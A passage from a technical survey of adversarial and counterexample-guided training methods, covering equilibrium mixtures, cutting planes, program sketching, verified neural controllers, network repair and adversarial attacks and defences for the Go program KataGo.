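The equal mixture, which draws old, weak policies as often as good ones, scored only 0.13 in the unseen town. This is good evidence that the weights matter. The evidence that equilibrium weights beat the latest policy is weaker. Both methods completely solved the mazes, which were easier than those in training, and the driving result rests on two runs, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.05. In the training environments, the equilibrium mixture retained the ability to do earlier tasks, which the latest policies had lost. This is partly to be expected, because the linear program chose the weights to maximise the worst score in those same environments.

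COvolve also implements only one side of a double oracle. Each new environment is a response to a mixture of policies, but each new policy is a response to a single environment. On the P/R table, such a loop would collect P1, P2 and P3 but never R, and its best mixture would have an expected loss of 0.567, compared with 0.3 for R.

Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, used mixtures on both sides. Their system, ASRO, evolves solvers for packing and routing problems against programs that generate difficult instances. A solver's loss is the percentage by which its result exceeds a reference value, usually the best known result or a proven bound. Over eight rounds, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, searches for a solver that does well against the current mixture of generators and a generator whose instances the current mixture of solvers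 handles badly. Some training instances always come from a fixed generator, which keeps the solvers from specialising too early.

In one task, a solver must put items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. One generator produced sequences that looked easy at first but later left space in the bins that was hard to fill. The next solver accepted a slightly worse immediate fit to keep more useful space. On a hard public benchmark with items in ascending order of size, ASRO's optimality gap was 12.45 per cent, against 40.02 per cent for the same program search trained on a fixed distribution.

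Ke and colleagues tested the effect of memory on the travelling salesman problem, in which the solver looks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The table gives average percentage gaps on a public benchmark, by number of cities.

| Training instances | Up to 200 | 201–500 | 501–1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed distribution | 0.77 | 1.99 | 3.40 | 4.20 |
| Five fixed kinds of layout | 0.44 | 1.17 | 2.03 | 3.66 |
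| Latest generator only | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.22 | 3.50 |
| Stored generators with equilibrium weights | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 2.82 |

Even an adversary without memory improved greatly on one fixed distribution, and ASRO improved on it further in every group. But the memoryless version removes both the stored programs and the weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether equal weights on the same generators would have done as well. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from extra computation. When Ke and colleagues gave ASRO and the fixed-distribution method 2,200 seconds each, ASRO's gaps were 0.32, 0.94, 2.42 and 3.99 per cent. These were still smaller than the fixed-distribution method's gaps in every group, though barely in the largest, and the equal-time test did not include the memoryless version.

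The system's estimated distance from equilibrium generally fell over the eight rounds. However, the estimate used best responses found by the same language-model search as in training, so it could have missed the same attacks.

### Hiding the draw, and counting the rounds

A mixture protects the policy only if the adversary can't see which member is in use. Suppose the engineer draws once between P1 and P2 and installs the result on every drone. An adversary who can study one drone then picks a2 against P1 or a3 against P2, and the loss is 1 either way. COvolve makes a new draw at the start of each episode, which is enough if the environment can't change in response to the policy during the episode. Wind meets this condition, but a human attacker may recognise the policy from its first few responses and adapt before the episode ends.

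Repeated attempts are another difficulty, because the equilibrium limits the average loss per attempt and an attacker may need only one success. With P1 in use 41 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries a2 five times has a 93 per cent chance of meeting P1 at least once. When one success is enough, a single policy like R, if one exists, may be better than a mixture with the same expected loss.

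To run the mixture, the engineer also has to either store every neural network with positive weight or train another network to imitate the mixture. She cannot average the networks' parameters instead, because averaging two networks does not produce one that behaves like the first 41 per cent of the time and like the second 59 per cent.

The number of rounds is harder to predict. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that tens or hundreds of rounds usually produce strong play, even in games with too many states to list. They also construct games in which the algorithm is extremely slow. In one, two players each choose a number, and the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the highest number. But the best response to any mixture of stored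 numbers is at most one above the largest of them, so the algorithm climbs at most one step per round. With 20-digit binary numbers, there are about a million options, and from a random start the algorithm needs at least 350,000 rounds on average. This game can be described with only a few dozen states, so a short description does not guarantee that the algorithm will finish quickly.

In another of their games, one player writes a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. With ten digits, an exact equilibrium needs all 1,024 strings, but the algorithm comes within 0.05 of equilibrium after about 40 rounds. An engineer who accepts a small gap from equilibrium can sometimes stop far earlier. Accepting a small gap doesn't help in the number game, because the gap stays large until the algorithm is close to the top.

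## Turning every counterexample into a permanent constraint

In a mixture, several policies share the stored attacks, and each has to do well only on average. The engineer can instead demand a single policy that withstands every stored attack. An attack that makes the current policy violate its requirement is a *counterexample*, and she requires all later policies to withstand it. "Constraint accumulation" describes this practice but isn't an established term. Researchers who automatically generate programs or controllers call it counterexample-guided synthesis, and optimisation researchers call it cutting planes or constraint generation.

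### The procedure

The procedure keeps a set A of attacks, which may start with only one, and a tolerance ε.

1. Find the policy θ and the smallest number t for which L(θ, a) ≤ t for every a in A.
2. Search for an attack whose loss against θ exceeds t by more than ε.
3. If the search finds one, add it to A, never remove it, and go back to step 1.
4. If no such attack exists, stop and return θ.

The adversary's step is the same as in the alternating loop, but the policy's step now contains a maximum over the stored attacks. A run that starts from a1 on the table with P1, P2, P3 and R goes as follows.

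| Round | Stored attacks | Policy | t | Worst attack on this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | P1 | 0 | a2 (loss 1) |
| 2 | a1, a2 | R | 0.3 | any attack (loss 0.3) |

In round 2, the largest loss on the two stored attacks is 1 for P1, 0.7 for P2, 1 for P3 and 0.3 for R. The procedure therefore chooses R, finds no attack that causes a larger loss, and stops without storing a3.

An engineer with a fixed requirement can use a simpler version. She sets t to one metre and accepts any controller that stays within it under every stored gust. The loop then ends when the search finds no gust that pushes the controller past one metre, or when no controller satisfies all the stored gusts, in which case those gusts prove that the requirement is impossible to meet.

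### Cutting planes

The term "cutting plane" comes from a picture of step 1. Suppose a single number x sets how the drone braces, from −1 (fully against the south) to 1 (fully against the north). Its drift is 0.9 + 0.7x metres in the south gust and 0.9 − 0.7x metres in the north gust, which matches the three settings in the drone's table. The picture has x on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis.

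The south gust requires t ≥ 0.9 + 0.7x, which rules out everything below a rising line. The lowest remaining point is x = −1, t = 0.2. At that setting the north gust pushes the drone 1.6 metres, so the engineer adds t ≥ 0.9 − 0.7x, which rules out everything below a falling line. The lowest remaining point is now x = 0, t = 0.9, which is the balanced setting. With more adjustable numbers, the constraints are bounded by planes instead of lines.

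Blankenship and Falk (1976), in *Infinitely constrained optimization problems*, extended cutting planes to problems with one constraint for every point of a continuous set, such as every possible gust. No computer can list them all, so the algorithm works with a finite set of constraints that grows. They proved that it converges when the functions are continuous and the sets of choices are compact (for lists of numbers, closed and bounded).

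They also allowed the algorithm to drop old constraints, but only when the functions are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Outside that case, dropping constraints can bring the cycling back. If the engineer keeps only the newest attack, for example, the procedure reduces to alternating best responses.

In *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) described the loop as alternating between optimisation and "pessimization", the search for the worst case. They presented it as a unified account of existing methods and also described the problem as a zero-sum game between a designer and an opponent.

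### Filling the holes in a program

The same loop can also write programs. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) introduced a language in which a programmer writes a "sketch", a program with holes in it, and a separate specification of what the finished program should do. The system fills the holes so that the program matches the specification on every input. It uses two SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. One proposes values for the holes, and the other searches for an input on which the result is wrong.

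One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word and returns a word with a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. The sketch is

NOT(x + ??) AND (x + ??)

where each ?? is a hole for a constant. With four-bit words there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to fill the holes. Suppose the verifier returns the four inputs below in turn.

| Stored inputs | Completions that are right on all of them |
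|---|---|
| none | 256 |
| 0000 | 27 |
| 0000, 0001 | 9 |
| 0000, 0001, 0011 | 3 |
| 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 | 1 |

The remaining completion has 0 in the first hole and 1 in the second, and it gives the right answer for all 16 inputs. In this case, four well-chosen tests were enough to find it.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues used the system to produce the most complex part of an AES cipher implementation in about an hour. The general problem is harder than NP-complete, but on real problems the search finished after solving only a few SAT instances. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, calls the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, usually shortened to CEGIS.

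### Why the procedure cannot cycle

In round k, Aₖ denotes the stored attacks, θₖ the policy, tₖ the bound, and aₖ the counterexample found. Three facts follow directly from the steps.

The bound, which is the smallest achievable t, never falls because any policy that keeps its loss within t on the larger set Aₖ₊₁ also does so on Aₖ.

Each counterexample aₖ is new to the set Aₖ, because policy θₖ has a loss of at most tₖ on every attack in Aₖ but more than tₖ + ε on aₖ.

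Each time the procedure chooses a previously rejected policy again, the bound must have risen by more than ε since the rejection. This is because aₖ stays in the set, so a later round can choose θₖ only if that round's bound is at least L(θₖ, aₖ), which is greater than tₖ + ε. With losses between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the same policy can come back at most nine times. In the version with a fixed requirement, it never comes back.

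The procedure also shows how much improvement is still possible. Let W* be the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve. Then

tₖ ≤ W* ≤ W(θₖ)

The lower bound holds because the best policy must also meet the stored constraints, and the upper bound holds because W* is the smallest worst-case loss. In the example, the bounds are 0 and 1 in round 1, and both are 0.3 in round 2. When the procedure stops, W(θ) is at most t + ε, so the policy is within ε of the best possible. Before then, the engineer gets the upper bound only if her search finds the worst attack. Any attack with a loss above t + ε is enough to continue the loop, but that loss may be lower than W(θₖ).

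The bound tₖ rises steadily, but successive policies don't necessarily improve, because W(θₖ) can go up as well as down. An engineer who stops early should therefore deploy the policy with the lowest measured worst case, which may not be the latest one.

In convex problems, she can also construct an acceptable policy before the loop finishes. Suppose she wants the least drift in the usual south gust, subject to the one-metre limit in both gusts. Her first solution, x = −1, exceeds the limit by 0.6 metres in the north gust, whereas the balanced setting stays 0.1 metres inside it. Mutapcic and Boyd blend two such solutions, giving the safe one a weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. This gives x ≈ −0.14, and the drift is then exactly one metre in the north gust and 0.8 metres in the south gust, down from 0.9 with the balanced setting. The method relies on convexity, so it doesn't work for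 blending the parameters of two neural networks.

### How many rounds it can take

If there are n possible attacks and one is stored at the start, the procedure can add at most n − 1 more. The double oracle algorithm stores policies as well as attacks, so its limit also counts the policies not yet stored. If the requirement is fixed and there are m possible policies, there can also be at most m rejections.

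Gusts vary continuously, so counting them gives no limit. Suppose instead that the loss cannot change too abruptly. For every policy, moving an attack by a distance r changes the loss by at most Cr, where C is the *Lipschitz constant*. A new counterexample has a loss above tₖ + ε, and every stored attack has a loss of at most tₖ against the same policy. The two losses differ by more than ε, so

distance from aₖ to any stored attack > ε/C

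A bounded space can hold only finitely many points that far apart. Suppose each attack is a point in a d-dimensional unit cube, C = 1, ε = 0.1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The cube splits into 10ᵈ cells with sides of 0.1. Two attacks in the same cell are at most 0.1 apart, so each cell can hold only one stored attack, and the procedure ends after at most about 10ᵈ rounds.

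If four numbers describe a gust (direction, force, duration and start time), the limit is 10,000 rounds. With twenty numbers, it is 10²⁰ rounds, which would take about three billion years at a thousand rounds per second. Halving the tolerance multiplies the limit by 2ᵈ, where d is how many numbers describe a gust.

These limits are for the worst case. In their numerical simulations of convex problems, Mutapcic and Boyd typically needed about ten rounds for a good approximate solution. Starting each optimisation from the previous solution cut the effort by a factor of 5 or 10. The total effort was then three or four times that of solving the problem with no uncertainty, excluding the search for worst cases.

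Without a tolerance, the procedure may never stop. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) quotes a theorem that if the set of solutions allowed at the start is compact, the Blankenship–Falk algorithm then either stops at an optimal solution or produces a sequence whose accumulation points are all optimal. Intermediate solutions usually violate some constraint that the algorithm hasn't yet added.

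Progress can also be slow because the most damaging attack is not always the most informative one to store. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (2023) describes a small problem where the standard algorithm needs more than 20 rounds to get within 10 per cent of the optimal value, although one well-chosen constraint would give the exact value immediately. Other ways of generating constraints can help. In a simple example in *An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems* (2019), a new algorithm finished in 3 rounds and 0.74 seconds, while the Blankenship–Falk algorithm took 14 rounds and 2.06 seconds. Each round of the new algorithm took longer, so it saved proportionally less time than rounds.

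### When no single policy is good enough

Without R in the table, the run changes.

| Round | Stored attacks | Policy | t | Worst attack on this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | P1 | 0 | a2 (loss 1) |
| 2 | a1, a2 | P2 | 0.7 | a3 (loss 1) |
| 3 | a1, a2, a3 | any specialist | 1 | none above 1 |

The procedure stops at 1, which correctly shows that no single policy does better. The engineer learns that more training on these three policies can't help. P1 is admissible again in round 3 because the bound has risen to the loss that ruled it out.

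An even mixture of P1, P2 and P3 has an expected loss of only 0.567 under every attack. The procedure misses it because step 1 considers only single policies. If the engineer lets θ stand for any mixture of the three, the same steps find the even mixture. In round 2, the procedure chooses the mixture of P1 and P2 from the previous section. It then adds a3, which raises the bound to 0.567, and stops.

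Turning every counterexample into a permanent constraint amounts to solving the earlier linear program for the policy's mixture while adding its constraints one at a time. The double oracle algorithm does the same and also adds policies as needed. Choosing a mixture still has the drawbacks described earlier.

### What the proof needs

The proof that the loop cannot cycle and ends near the best possible worst case depends on three conditions:

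1. Exact fitting: step 1 finds a policy that meets every stored constraint at the smallest possible t.
2. A complete verifier: the search finds a violation whenever one exists.
3. Constraints whose validity doesn't depend on the current opponent: a requirement that was right when the engineer stored it remains right for all later policies.

Exact fitting is harder here than in the other methods because one policy has to handle every stored attack. With an archive scored by averages, any improvement in the average helps, even if the policy gets worse on some attacks, and a mixture can assign different attacks to different policies. Under accumulated constraints, if the policy still fails a stored attack, the search may return that attack again. A milder error is to satisfy all the constraints at a larger t than necessary. Each counterexample is then still new, but t is no longer a lower bound,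 and the final policy may be far from the best.

Without a complete verifier, the loop may stop too early. The lower bound still holds, because it depends only on the stored attacks, but the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. Mutapcic and Boyd acknowledge that with an approximate search one can't even be sure that a solution meets its constraints. The double oracle's stopping test has the same weakness. The Pareto archive IPCA needs no complete search, because its guarantee covers only stored tests.

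Some constraints remain valid when the policy changes. "Drift less than a metre in this gust", for example, is a sensible demand on any controller. The counterexamples in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), however, depend on the policy. An agent learned to cross a grid from 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered the unsafe cells, yet the learned policy had an 82.6 per cent chance of entering them within 64 steps. A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly, returned counterexamples in the form of sets of paths whose total probability exceeded the permitted limit.

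These paths break the limit only because the rejected policy takes them too often, and another policy might take them rarely enough to be safe. Zhou and Li keep all the counterexamples but use them as examples of behaviour to steer away from, and they check each new policy afresh. With a limit of 20 per cent, their method produced a policy with a 19.0 per cent chance of entering an unsafe cell.

An invalid constraint can do lasting damage. Suppose a simulator bug produces an impossible gust that causes a loss of 1 for every policy in the table, including R. Once the engineer stores it, t is 1, every specialist satisfies all the constraints, and the procedure may return P1. Equilibrium weights don't help, because the adversary's mixture puts all its weight on the impossible gust, and every policy is then a best response. An archive scored by averages is more robust here, since the gust adds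 the same amount to every policy's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Complete verifiers for neural networks

Small neural networks can come close to meeting all three conditions. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. This makes the network piecewise linear, so a solver for linear arithmetic can search all its inputs. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) used one to check requirements such as "the predicted house price must not fall when the number of rooms rises". Because linear arithmetic is decidable, the solver always finds a counterexample if there is one.

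The network was trained on the counterexamples, but the guarantee came from a separate correction to each prediction. Before the network predicts a house's price, for example, the solver looks for an otherwise identical house with fewer rooms that the network values more highly. If there is one, the system uses the highest such price, so having more rooms never lowers the prediction. This search took a few seconds on standard datasets, while searching the whole input space for the worst violation in a single feature took 48 minutes.

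*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies the full loop to a simulated spacecraft. The 12-kilogram craft has to dock with another, using thrusters that push with up to one newton in each of two directions. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second, plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre of distance from the target. Its state consists of two numbers for position and two for velocity.

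Ordinary reinforcement learning was not reliable on this task. Almost all the networks tested docked successfully in simulation, but their safety varied widely. In 4,000 trials each, networks with two layers of 16 units were safe 30 per cent of the time, those with two layers of 32 units 5 per cent, and those with two layers of 64 units 100 per cent. Even 4,000 safe flights don't prove that a controller is safe, since one that fails on average once in 2,000 flights would have about a 14 per cent chance of passing such a test.

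To prove that a controller is safe, Mandal and colleagues trained a second network alongside it, a *Lyapunov barrier certificate*, which assigns a number to every state. It must satisfy three requirements:

- every starting state has a value of at most 1;
- from any state with a value of at most 1, outside the docking area, one time step lowers the value by at least 0.0000001;
- every unsafe state has a value of at least 1.00001.

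The value then falls throughout the flight, so the craft can't enter an unsafe state. Since the value has a lower limit, it can't fall forever, and the craft must eventually dock. The verifier has to examine only one time step from each state, whereas checking whole flights would require chaining together at least 50 copies of the controller.

The controller had two layers of 20 units and the certificate had two layers of 30. Each network took four inputs, and together they had about 1,700 parameters. In each round, Mandal and colleagues trained both networks until the loss was zero on all the stored states. The complete verifier Marabou then searched for a state that violated a requirement. They added that state and several nearby ones to the training data, to discourage the networks from fitting just one point. They repeated this process for up to 12 hours.

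The standard form of certificate succeeded in only one run, from the smallest starting area. Fixing the certificate's values in advance for docked and unsafe states made training easier. Runs from larger areas used a chain of controllers, each bringing the craft into the area that the next had already been proven to handle. The rounds in the table are for the last controller trained.

| Starting square | Controllers | Successful runs | Average rounds | Most rounds |
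|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres wide | 1 | 5 of 5 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 6 metres wide | 1 | 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 metres wide | 2 | 5 of 5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 8 metres wide | 1 | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| 22 metres wide | 5 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The successful runs needed far fewer rounds than the maximum of 10,000 that follows from the spacing argument in four dimensions with C = 1 and ε = 0.1. The largest area took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of the five runs at each stage.

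Reaching zero loss on the stored states satisfies the exact-fitting condition, but training isn't guaranteed to reach it, and some runs timed out. Marabou is complete for these networks, but its proof applies to a simplified model of orbital motion without sensor errors or unexpected forces. The stored states remain valid tests because the requirements don't change between rounds. The experiment compared certificates rather than ways of keeping counterexamples, so it doesn't show how much accumulating them contributed.

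The docking guarantee also sets only a loose limit on how long docking can take. If the value falls by 0.0000001 per step, it could take ten million steps to fall by 1, but networks of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps in simulation.

### Verified controllers since then

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies three obstacles to handling larger systems. Counterexamples become very sparse as the number of dimensions grows, so they are hard to find and eliminate. Verification becomes slow, and checking a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system could take more than two hours. The area the network marks as safe also tends to shrink during training, sometimes to nothing.

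The safe area shrinks because the requirements apply only to states that the network marks as safe, so the network can remove a counterexample by no longer marking that state as safe. Mandal and colleagues limit this by requiring the certificate to cover a fixed starting area. Yang and colleagues instead add a training penalty that keeps a state in the safe area if the state is acceptable itself and leads into that area in one step. They also remove counterexamples in batches with a fast, incomplete search before using the complete verifier, which finds only one at a time. They obtained verified networks for all nine control tasks in their benchmark.

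In later work, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses the computation required for verification, and *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) deals with systems made of several connected parts.

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train controllers for systems whose equations of motion are unknown. They estimate the equations from recorded data, assuming that the motion is a combination of known functions, and then train a controller and certificate with added counterexamples. Their solver is too conservative close to the target state, so they exclude a small ball around that state and prove stability there separately. If the recordings contain errors, they require the certificate to hold for every model consistent with the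 data, so the proof does not depend on one estimated model being exactly right. They have so far tested the method only on numerical examples.

In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose the certificates, and a logical solver or the proof assistant Lean checks them. A proposed certificate may fail on an old counterexample. The system can test each proposal against the stored counterexamples first, which takes little compute, and reject any that fail without running the full check. However, the model may still never propose a certificate that passes.

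## What happens to accumulated constraints when the policy is a neural network

The proof that accumulated constraints prevent cycling assumes that the policy fits every constraint exactly, the verifier is complete, and the constraints stay valid. Mandal and colleagues came close to meeting all three assumptions with two small networks. With larger networks, training usually satisfies the constraints only approximately, the verifier misses some violations, and some of the constraints may be wrong.

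### From requirements to penalties

An engineer can rarely solve for network parameters that meet every stored requirement exactly. Instead, she adds the counterexamples to the training data and penalises violations:

training loss = ordinary loss + α × (sum of violations on the stored attacks)

The weight α determines how well a stored constraint holds, as the drone with one adjustable number x shows. The engineer wants the least drift in the usual south gust, 0.9 + 0.7x metres, and has stored a north gust in which the drift, 0.9 − 0.7x, must not exceed one metre. Past that limit, each centimetre she removes from the drift in the south gust adds a centimetre to the violation in the north gust. If α is below 1, the gain always outweighs the penalty, so training goes all the way to x = −1. The north gust then pushes the drone 1.6 metres, the same as if she had never stored it. If α is above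 1, x stops at about −0.14 and the limit holds. If the penalty is on the square of the violation instead, the drift always settles above the limit, by 1/(2α) metres, or 5 centimetres when α is 10.

A network uses the same parameters to handle every stored attack, so an update that removes one violation can bring back another. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) call this *deadlock* in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*. Their network defines a set of safe states, and the controller must be able to push the system back inside from any state on the set's edge. Motors have limited force, so no permitted command is strong enough at some of these edge states. Those states are the counterexamples, and changing the network to remove one can create another elsewhere on the edge.

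Their remedy is to train on many counterexamples at once. The search starts from a batch of edge states, half random and half left over from the previous search, and the network trains on a weighted combination of the worst of them. This helps in the drone example. At x = 0.5, the drift is 1.25 metres in the south gust and 0.55 in the north gust. If each gust's weight grows exponentially with its drift, the south gust gets 67 per cent of the weight and the north 33 per cent. The combined step moves x towards the balanced setting at a third of full strength, and at x = 0 the two gusts' contributions cancel out.

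Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum. With one counterexample at a time, training never finished. Training took 2.5 hours with batches of 10, 1.88 hours with 50 or 100, and 11 hours with 500, because large batches take a long time to prepare. A batch can't help if no setting of the network's parameters satisfies all the requirements. The search also replaces the batch in every round, so the batch doesn't serve as an archive of earlier counterexamples.

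### Counterexample-guided repair

*Counterexample-guided repair* applies the procedure from the previous section to a trained network that violates some requirement. Step 1 now finds the best-performing parameters that meet the requirement on every stored counterexample. Performance can be measured by the original training loss or by closeness to the original parameters. Step 2 searches all allowed inputs for the one that violates the requirement most, and the loop stops when no input violates it.

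Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that if this loop stops, the final network meets the requirement on every allowed input, and no other network that does so performs better. This is because step 1 chose the best network under only some of the constraints, and adding the rest can't make a better one available. If step 1 finds only a local optimum, the result is a local optimum too.

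It is harder to say when the loop stops.

| Case | Is the loop certain to stop? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, linear requirement, bounded inputs | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, linear requirement, bounded inputs | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | No |
| Any model, if the search returns any violation and not the worst one | No |

For a linear model, the worst violation always lies at one of the finitely many corners of the input region, so the loop runs out of counterexamples. For a neural network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and moves when the parameters change. Most practical requirements on networks belong in the row marked "unknown".

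In the last row's example, a model has one parameter θ, which should be as close to zero as possible while satisfying θ ≥ x for every x between 0 and 1. A search for the worst violation returns x = 1, and the loop ends with θ = 1. But a search that returns any violation might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each time, θ rises just enough to satisfy the newest constraint, so it never gets past 1/2. The tolerance ε from the previous section would prevent this, although the final θ could then be up to ε too low.

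In practice, Boetius and colleagues found no sign of this problem. They repaired networks for recognising handwritten digits, avoiding aircraft collisions, predicting collisions between particles and indexing databases. For the digit and aircraft networks, which were larger, finding the worst violation usually meant fewer rounds, but each search took so long that accepting the first violation was faster in most cases. Some repairs failed with either method.

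Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, extend the loop to agents that act over many steps. Simulating whole runs to check each parameter change takes too much computation, so they propose a second network, a *safety critic*, to predict whether a starting state will lead to an unsafe one. The critic brings back a form of cycling. Once it learns to recognise the first policy's failures, the policy changes to avoid them. If the critic then learns only from the new policy's failures, it may forget the old ones, the policy may return to its original parameters, and the cycle can repeat forever. Keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this. Boetius and Leue have not tested the method in experiments.

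### What a clean search shows

Complete verification is infeasible for most large networks, so engineers have to use a *falsifier*, a search that reports only genuine violations but may miss some. Falsifiers are useful for training. In the digit-recognition repairs, one was about ten times as fast as the complete verifier and sometimes found larger violations. But when the falsifier found nothing more, Boetius and colleagues ran the verifier, which often found further counterexamples.

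Without a verifier, the meaning of a clean result depends on how the engineer searched for failures. The simplest search is random sampling. Suppose a finished controller fails in a share p of all gusts, and she tests it on n gusts drawn independently from the local weather. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the controller passes 3,000 such tests, she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in no more than 0.1 per cent of gusts.

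This bound applies to the failure rate in ordinary weather, not to the worst-case loss. If the drone crashes in one gust in ten million, 3,000 draws will almost certainly miss that gust, but an adversary has to find only that one to cause a crash. The quadcopter results show a similar gap between random sampling and deliberate search. In random samples, 99 per cent of the edge states were free of violations, and the mean severity was 1.75 on Liu and colleagues' scale. When they gave their search more samples and time than in training, it found a state with a severity of 15.19.

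A directed search is better at finding rare failures, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to it because its trials aren't random draws. Its success also depends on its settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defences against 432 versions of one learned attacker, each with different settings. The strongest 5 per cent of attackers, about 22, overlapped very little from one defence to another. An engineer who tunes an adversary against one policy and reuses it on the next may therefore find no failures, even if the new policy is no safer.

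### Requirements that are wrong or that conflict

The drone's one-metre drift limit in both gusts allows any x between about −0.14 and 0.14. Suppose a faulty simulator adds 0.1 metres to the drift in the north gust. The allowed range shrinks to between 0 and 0.14, and the least possible drift in the usual south gust rises from 0.8 to 0.9 metres. The overcautious controller now performs worse in everyday conditions to guard against a danger that doesn't exist. If the error is 0.3 metres, no x keeps the drift within the limit in both gusts.

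If the constraints conflict, an exact solver would report it, whereas gradient training with penalties reaches a compromise that leaves some loss on the stored attacks. The engineer can't tell from that loss whether the constraints conflict, the network is too small, or training needs more time.

Correct requirements can also lead to overcaution. A barrier network can avoid violations by marking fewer states as safe, as Yang and colleagues described. Liu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards a larger safe set, and its highest setting made the set 3.3 times as large. They also compared their method with a standard planning controller. Both kept the system safe in about 99 per cent of trials or more, but the planner's safe set was only 8 per cent as large, a difference that the safety rate alone doesn't show.

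### Attack and defence in Go

The most thorough test of these methods on a strong neural network used KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches, and it becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo in 2022 and 2023. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that these adversaries won more than 97 per cent of games, although amateur players beat them easily. They win by leading KataGo into serious mistakes. In the main attack, KataGo fails to see that a ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger. The attack is called "cyclic" because of this shape, not because of cycling in training. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training but could not see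 its parameters. It used about a tenth of KataGo's training compute, and it still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo used ten million visits.

Three defences followed, which Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested against both old and newly trained adversaries.

The first defence came from KataGo's developers, who from December 2022 started a small share of the program's practice games from hand-built positions that contained the weakness. The second was *iterated adversarial training*. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table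 gives the adversaries' win rates.

| Defence | Old adversaries | Newly trained adversaries | Adversary's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 0% | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| | | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 0% and 3% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | A few per cent | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
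| | | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| | | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The May 2024 version had trained on positions from both adversaries that beat the December version. One of them fell from a 91 per cent win rate to none in 200 games, and the other from 65 per cent to 3. Another adversary then needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to win most of its games. (A GPU-day here is one day's work by one V100 graphics processor.)

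The 467 per cent figure for the transformer is misleading because it includes all the training the adversary inherited from Wang and colleagues' original. The extra training took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program. The result rules out the convolutional network as the sole cause of the weakness.

All of these new adversaries started from some version of the original adversary, so the tests are less independent than they would be with adversaries trained from scratch. But the adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round KataGo found a cyclic attack even though it started from an early version that didn't yet use the cyclic attack and had no access to KataGo's intermediate versions.

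Iterated training made KataGo harder to beat at high visits, where two of the three new adversaries won only 4 or 5 per cent of games. It is unclear how much harder KataGo became, because progress in training an adversary is difficult to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits, so an adversary that has stopped improving may not have reached its limit.

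### Old weaknesses or new ones

Two things could explain why nine rounds were not enough. KataGo could have been cycling, losing its defence against early attacks as it learned to withstand later ones. Or it could have retained its old defences while the adversary kept finding new attacks.

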